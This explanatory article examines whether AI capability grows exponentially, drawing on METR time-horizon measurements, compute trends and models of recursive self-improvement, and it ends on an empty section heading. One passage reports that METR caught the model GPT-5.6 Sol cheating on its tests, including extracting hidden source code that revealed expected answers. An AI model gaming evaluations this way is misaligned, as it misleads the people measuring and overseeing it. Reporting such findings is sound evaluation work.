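# Whether AI capability grows exponentially, and whether it could lead to thinking that humans cannot imagine

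## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do. Over the past decade, that range has widened from labelling photographs to writing software and proving theorems, and people who follow the field often describe the growth as exponential. Many of them add that if it continues far enough past the human level, machines will have thoughts that people cannot have or even imagine. The first claim is about how fast abilities grow, and the second is about whether more ability ever becomes a different kind of thinking.

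Evidence that AI capability grows exponentially is not evidence that it could lead to thinking humans cannot imagine, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the number of AI systems doubled every year while each one kept working at the level of a competent engineer. After thirty years there would be about a billion times as many systems, but their kind of thinking would not have changed, and a patient person could follow any part of their work. Alternatively, ability could grow by the same small amount each year, and the systems could still at some point begin to form ideas that humans could not grasp.

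The claims also have separate origins. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway growth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an "intelligence explosion". He declined to speculate about the later machines in the chain, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he expected the change to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's Good collection).

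The idea of a future that nobody can foresee came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. He used "the Singularity" to mean a point at which existing models must be discarded, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier in conversation, apparently to mean ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity.

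Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted ideas about a singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, an online forum, ties these respectively to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to Vinge and to Good. The schools do not fit together very well. In its strong form, Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth and typically exponential curves, which would let people predict it, whereas the Event Horizon holds that they cannot. Anyone who cites a smooth curve as proof that the future is unknowable is therefore combining two conflicting claims.

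### Four shapes of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means fast, but in mathematics it means growth by a constant factor per unit of time, so that the doubling time stays fixed. Exponential growth can be slow. Something that grows by 1% a year takes about seventy years to double. Here is how a starting value of 100 changes under four different rules.

| Period | Linear (add 100) | Exponential (double) | Hyperbolic | S-shaped (ceiling 10,000) |
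|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 114 | 198 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 133 | 388 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 160 | 748 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,391 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,200 | 267 | 2,443 |
| 6 | 700 | 6,400 | 400 | 3,926 |
| 7 | 800 | 12,800 | 800 | 5,639 |
| 8 | 900 | 25,600 | infinite | 7,211 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every period, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling, here from 100% in the first period to 12.5% in the last.

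Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. The column follows the formula 800/(8 − t), where t is the number of periods elapsed. Going from 100 to 200 takes four periods, from 200 to 400 takes two, from 400 to 800 takes one, and the next doubling would take half a period. The intervals keep halving and add up to eight periods, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings before period 8 and reaches infinity at that definite date. For most of the run, though, this column has the lowest values in the table, and at period 6 it is still behind the straight line.

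No real quantity becomes infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, observes that in finite natural systems friction typically slows growth well before it could become infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Such a curve starts out exponential, passes an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard case, the logistic curve, the growth rate is the exponential rate multiplied by (1 − x/K), where x is the present value and K the ceiling. While x is a small fraction of K, this factor is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. At period 3 in the table, the S-curve is at 748 and the true exponential at 800. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, here between periods 6 and 7.

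Early growth is a poor guide to the limit. Raising K a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, increases the value at period 3 by only about 7%, from 748 to 799. An observer whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell the two curves apart. By period 5 the difference is clearer, at 2,443 against 3,190, but the lower curve is already about a quarter of the way to its limit.

### What is supposed to be growing

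The claim that "AI is growing exponentially" needs to specify which quantity is growing. There are at least three possibilities: what goes into the systems, how they score on tests, or what they get done in the world.

Inputs are the easiest to count. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors: computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call the growth rate of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound too, but tenfold growth each year for a decade would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

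How fast ability rises depends on how it scales with effective compute. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the step before, then tenfold growth in compute each year produces one step a year, so ability grows linearly while compute grows exponentially. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think that either relationship, or anything in between, could turn out to be right, so a chart of computing power isn't enough to determine how fast ability is rising.

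Test scores measure ability more directly, but most have a ceiling. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, usually gives a percentage score, so its curve must eventually flatten as it nears 100. At that point the test can no longer measure much improvement, so the flat curve doesn't show that ability has stopped growing.

People mostly care about ability in the world, which comes in two easily confused kinds. Genewein and colleagues distinguish effectiveness, doing on its own what no system could do before, from efficiency, doing the same thing with fewer resources. They cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and a little under a thousand in ten. This steep exponential decline might upend whole industries, yet it could run its full course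 without any system learning to do anything new.

### AGI, superintelligence and the idea of a threshold

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary widely. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since existing systems already outperform people at many things, the first AGI in this sense would be superhuman in many subjects from the start. It would improve on its predecessors mainly in the areas where they still fell short of people.

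Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who abbreviate it to ASI, use a stricter definition that compares the system with large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because specialists with newer tools might spend the decade building an ASI and then give it the problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are not ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system at expert level in everything and above it in nothing would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

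Both definitions are based on results, so neither settles whether a machine's thinking would differ in kind from ours. A million copies of an AGI working in parallel might qualify as ASI even if no single copy was a genius, though Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question which problems such a group could solve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is good at work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do. Only the quality form bears directly on whether machines would think differently from us, but Bostrom adds that each form could eventually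 bring about the others, so a system that is only faster than us might still lead to one that thinks differently.

Thinking that differs in quality, and not just in speed, would require a threshold, which is a level of some underlying quantity above which an ability appears and below which it is absent rather than merely weaker. Uranium below its critical mass, for example, cannot sustain even a weak chain reaction. Vinge had something like this in mind when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If a threshold lies between dogs and people, speed alone will never carry the dog across it, although Vinge granted that clever rewiring might. Whether AI could differ from us in kind then depends on whether another threshold lies above us.

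A system can improve quickly without crossing a threshold. An ability that rises from 1% success to 90% within a year was already present at the start and has become much stronger. A system could also take decades to reach and cross a real threshold.

### What "unimaginable" can mean

Some of what people call unimaginable is only unforeseen, and people can appreciate it once they see it. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised the expert commentators. Lee had not expected creativity from a machine, but Genewein and colleagues recount that he afterwards called the move creative and beautiful. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), an email exchange in which Vinge took part, starts from the harder question of whether humans could understand posthumans at all. A thought that humans cannot imagine in this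 stronger sense could be any of three things.

Thinking that humans cannot imagine might be an experience that we cannot have but can still describe and learn facts about. Bees see ultraviolet light. No human knows what that looks like to a bee, if it looks like anything, but physicists can measure the wavelength and botanists can photograph the ultraviolet markings on petals. *Limits and epistemological barriers to the human knowledge of the natural world* (2023) describes a similar case in physics. We will probably never get direct information about anything smaller than the Planck length, which is far below the size of an atomic nucleus, but we may be able to learn about that domain indirectly, through theory and observable effects.

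Thinking that humans cannot imagine might involve a structure too large to hold in mind at once. A chess player can follow any one line of play and can define the complete tree of possible games exactly, but cannot survey the tree. Neither could a superintelligence, since an exhaustive search is too large even for very advanced computers. The obstacle is time and memory. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, lists the brain's limited speed among the constraints on what is possible, because a problem that takes longer to solve than the time available remains unsolved. Paper, computers and colleagues extend this limit, and a person can still understand each separate piece.

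Or it might be a concept that no human language could express, however much people enlarged the language. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's ways of forming concepts cannot reach some truth or property. Nobody can give an example, because stating the concept would show that language can express it. The nearest cases are concepts that people once lacked and later acquired. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained only on science from the centuries before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. A scholar in 1600 lacked the same concepts and could not have put general relativity into any language he knew. Later scholars invented the missing mathematics, and physics students now learn the theory at university. Human languages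 can therefore grow a long way, but it remains an open question whether they can grow to express everything.

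## The view that AI capability grows exponentially

The most widely cited evidence that AI capability grows exponentially comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. When METR plots these horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, the leading models released since 2019 lie close to a straight line. This means that their time horizons have multiplied by roughly the same factor in each equal period, which is exponential growth.

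Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because AI systems were reaching the ceilings of ordinary benchmarks faster and faster, whereas people can always set longer tasks.

People who accept the trend make claims of very different strength. Kwa and colleagues consider the exponential robust, but add that a horizon always depends on the subject, the choice of tasks and the skill of the human testers. In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Popular versions tend to drop these limits. Dror Poleg, who keeps a public chart of METR's figures, describes the length of software work that AI can complete "reliably" as growing exponentially, although the figures are for a 50% success rate. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026),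 written by a METR employee for Planned Obsolescence, makes the boldest of these claims, raising a month-old forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of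 running estimates.

Skilled people with about five years' experience on average were then timed doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

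Each AI model, working with software that let it use tools, then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on two-thirds of half-hour tasks and one-third of two-hour tasks, and it should reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

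Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

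A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

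The human times also measure how long a newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

### The series and its doubling times

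In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The table below gives those estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Planned Obsolescence, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder. OpenAI makes o3 and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

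| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
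| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the date from which the trend line is fitted. METR fitted the line over three periods, using both the old tasks and the new ones. The last column shows the doubling times from the new tasks as growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
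|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept its old estimates for them when calculating the trend over the longest period. For the period since 2023, the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The models had not changed, but the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

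Strictly exponential growth has a single doubling time, so the shortening of the doubling time from one period to the next is a problem for the claim. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), though they had little confidence in a 2024–2025 trend based on seven models. Growth may have switched from a slower exponential to a faster one around 2023 or 2024. A later fit by METR, which Poleg reproduces with models up to April 2026, supports this to some extent. It gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, so the more recent rate had hardly changed.

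The other reading is that growth keeps accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review, published in November, of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Steady growth appears in several sets of results, whatever its exact rate. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days in the original data, almost the same as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems from real projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days.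 That doubling time is probably too short, because the time estimates for the easiest problems were too low, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

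Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope.

The agreement across tests covers only what people have tested, and two critics question how much can be concluded from it. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside AI companies are much shorter and grow more slowly than those on tests. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not always mean the same gain in ability.

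### Readings near the limit of the tests

The most recent points on the chart are the least certain. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its curve-fitting software had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

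Even the correct formula can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's measured horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results from many very long tasks would constrain that end of the curve, but the suite has few such tasks.

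Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR has human times for only 5 of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the figure. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

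These errors matter a lot for estimating what Opus 4.6 can do, but much less for estimating the trend. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two-hundredfold in 35 months, doubling seven to eight times, or about once every four and a half months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, the average doubling time would rise only to a little over five months.

Errors at the very top of the range are a bigger problem for it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview therefore mostly reflects the upper limit of the tests.

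METR (2026) encountered a different difficulty when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

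The highest and lowest readings are more than four doublings apart only because METR scored the same runs in different ways. METR does not consider any of the readings robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend, so this judgement can't be used as evidence for the trend.

METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results in November from evaluations relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on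 work that needs judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap is probably due to how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Nearly all the tasks used for the original chart were of that kind, so the evidence for exponential growth is strongest for checkable work and provides little information about how fast judgement improves.

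### Why horizons might double steadily

A trend is easier to trust if there is some reason for it. The philosopher Toby Ord has applied a simple model to METR's data that suggests one. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

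n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At a per-step success rate of 99%, the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. That improvement would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. When failures are rare, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If developers cut the failure rate by the same proportion every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

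If each step in the real series is one minute of human work, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 18% per step, and Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to about 0.1%. On this picture, models can progress from managing a few minutes of work to managing a working day without any dramatic change, by making far fewer fatal mistakes.

A mistake causes a run to fail only if the model doesn't correct it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. The researchers attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger reasoning and better tool use.

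The constant failure rate model fits the data fairly well but not exactly. If the failure rate is constant, an AI model's 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, whatever that rate is. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Part of the difference may come from the logistic curve, which, as METR noted in March, tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, which includes the constant failure rate as a special case but allows the risk to rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve.

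GPT-5 succeeded in every run on many two-hour tasks and in none on many others. This is harder to reconcile with the simplest form of the model, in which every step has the same independent chance of success, because each task should then have succeeded in about half of the runs. It may be better to think of p as the share of all possible steps that an AI knows how to do. A longer task contains more steps, so it is more likely to include one that the AI fails on every attempt. The arithmetic stays the same, but progress now means learning to do more kinds of steps, not just making fewer random errors.

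The assumption of an unbroken chain also gets weaker as tasks get longer. Planned Obsolescence points out that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, but teams routinely split up month-long projects. If AI systems could also split up long projects, a system that consistently managed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without any change in p. Planned Obsolescence argues that this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a large project cleanly enough may itself take months.

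The model does not explain why the failure rate should fall by a steady proportion. A possible explanation is a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls as model size, data and compute grow. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of this error by the same proportion, so if compute grows tenfold every year, that part falls by the same proportion every year. But nobody has shown that failures in the middle of a long task must follow the same rule.

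### The growth of inputs

The second piece of evidence for the exponential view is that the inputs to AI have long grown at a fairly constant rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, combining growth in hardware, spending and algorithms. Computing power per dollar has improved steadily for six decades, while the figures for spending and algorithms cover about one decade. Hardware and spending together give growth of 3.75 times a year, which is close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth separately observed in the compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade.

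Researchers estimated the figure for algorithms by measuring how much computation a current method needs to match an old result, such as the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition program, achieved in 2012. That amount has fallen smoothly, perhaps because most of the decline came from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Other researchers estimate that the gain for modern models is sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would bring the growth of effective compute to more than twentyfold a year.

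Spending is the factor most likely to reach a limit. If it stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, which is slower but still exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply today's effective compute by about a thousand.

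None of this establishes how fast ability grows. Scaling laws have predicted the benefits of extra compute well over limited ranges, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions sometimes break down. Comparing the two exponentials shows how loosely compute and ability are connected. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year throughout, each tenfold increase has come with a horizon 3.6 times as long since 2019, about 7 times as long since 2023, and 17 times as long since 2024. A fixed law connecting compute to ability would give roughly the same multiple each time. Perhaps effective compute has recently grown faster than the estimate, or reinforcement learning has directed more of it towards the kind of task METR sets. In the second case, horizons on those tasks would be rising faster than ability in general.

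## The view that growth will outrun an exponential

Some researchers expect AI's doubling time to shrink, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If better systems do that research faster, each improvement should bring the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

The argument goes back to Good's 1965 account of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that such a loop could produce hyperbolic growth to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument as a chain of premises. It depends heavily on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation improved by only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed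 twice the first gain.

In recent versions of this view, the loop can run without a machine that beats people at everything. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be strongest if AI could do all AI research, but they think a weaker form is plausibly running already, in which AI systems create or select training data for their successors. Better software also lets the same hardware run more copies of a system, so the research workforce can grow without new data centres.

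### The arithmetic of the loop

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, R for all the research effort that has ever gone into it, and r for the number of times A doubles each time R doubles. Then A is proportional to R^r. Now suppose that the software does all the research itself on a fixed stock of hardware, so that the effort added each year is proportional to A. The percentage growth of R is then proportional to A/R, which is the same as A^(1 − 1/r). In percentage terms A grows r times as fast as R, and multiplying by A gives the amount by which it grows:

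dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − 1/r)

When r is 1, the exponent is also 1, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. When r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Growth of A | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | linear | 2 | 1,023 years |
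| 0.8 | slower than exponential | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | hyperbolic | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

At r = 2 the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. At r = 1.2 it gets there in about nine years.

The outcome depends heavily on r, which is hard to measure. Estimating it requires knowing how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues collected, threefold and sixfold a year, amount to 1.6 and 2.6 doublings a year. If cumulative research effort doubled once a year over the same period, r is between 1.6 and 2.6. If it doubled twice a year, r is between 0.8 and 1.3, and it is unclear whether the loop would speed up or slow down. r can also change over time, and it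 must eventually fall below 1 if there is a limit to how good software can get on given hardware.

The model also leaves out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes hardware as well as labour. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas formula for work with two inputs, and here it would make research output proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With fixed hardware, ten times the labour then yields only about 3.2 times the research, and r has to reach 2 before the loop can sustain even exponential growth. Better algorithms might reduce the computing power some experiments need, which would lower the required r.

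A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress, as long as people keep adding hardware and researchers. Suppose each unit of progress enables AI to contribute a further s units, which enable s² more, and so on. When s is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − s) units. At s = 0.5, progress stays twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but growth remains exponential. Similarly, a lump of uranium just short of critical mass multiplies neutrons from an outside source without exploding. So evidence that AI has doubled the pace of AI research would not be enough to show that growth has become hyperbolic.

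### Whether progress has sped up

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration. The first was its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks, and the second was the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The other two were indexes built from mathematics tests and from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that require working code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola.

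A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors mainly over the following six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

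The feedback argument predicts a line that keeps getting steeper. The two straight lines here, the second steeper than the first, also show acceleration, but they suggest that developers found a better method around 2024 and then progressed steadily at a higher rate. Continuing acceleration is still possible, since several of the curved fits did nearly as well.

A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so, like METR's original tasks, they are biased towards checkable work.

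Another apparent jump came with Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed a feedback loop among the possible causes but thought others more plausible. One was that Mythos might just be a much bigger model, since it reportedly cost about five times more to use than its predecessors. Data from outside the company could not show which explanation was right.

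### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR had better data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's records on research, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the strongest evidence for the feedback view.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores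 may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this guess properly. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

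There is abundant public evidence on automation, but it is difficult to convert into a rate of progress. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on Claude's own ratings of the work. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) calculated in July that if coding had taken half of a researcher's time, eight times the code would yield √8, or about 2.8, times the research output under a Cobb-Douglas formula. This assumes that the code is as good as before and that AI helps with nothing else.

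Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Self-reports also depend on the wording of the question. In a separate survey in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work (METR, 2026).

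### Why a doubled pace needs far more than doubled labour

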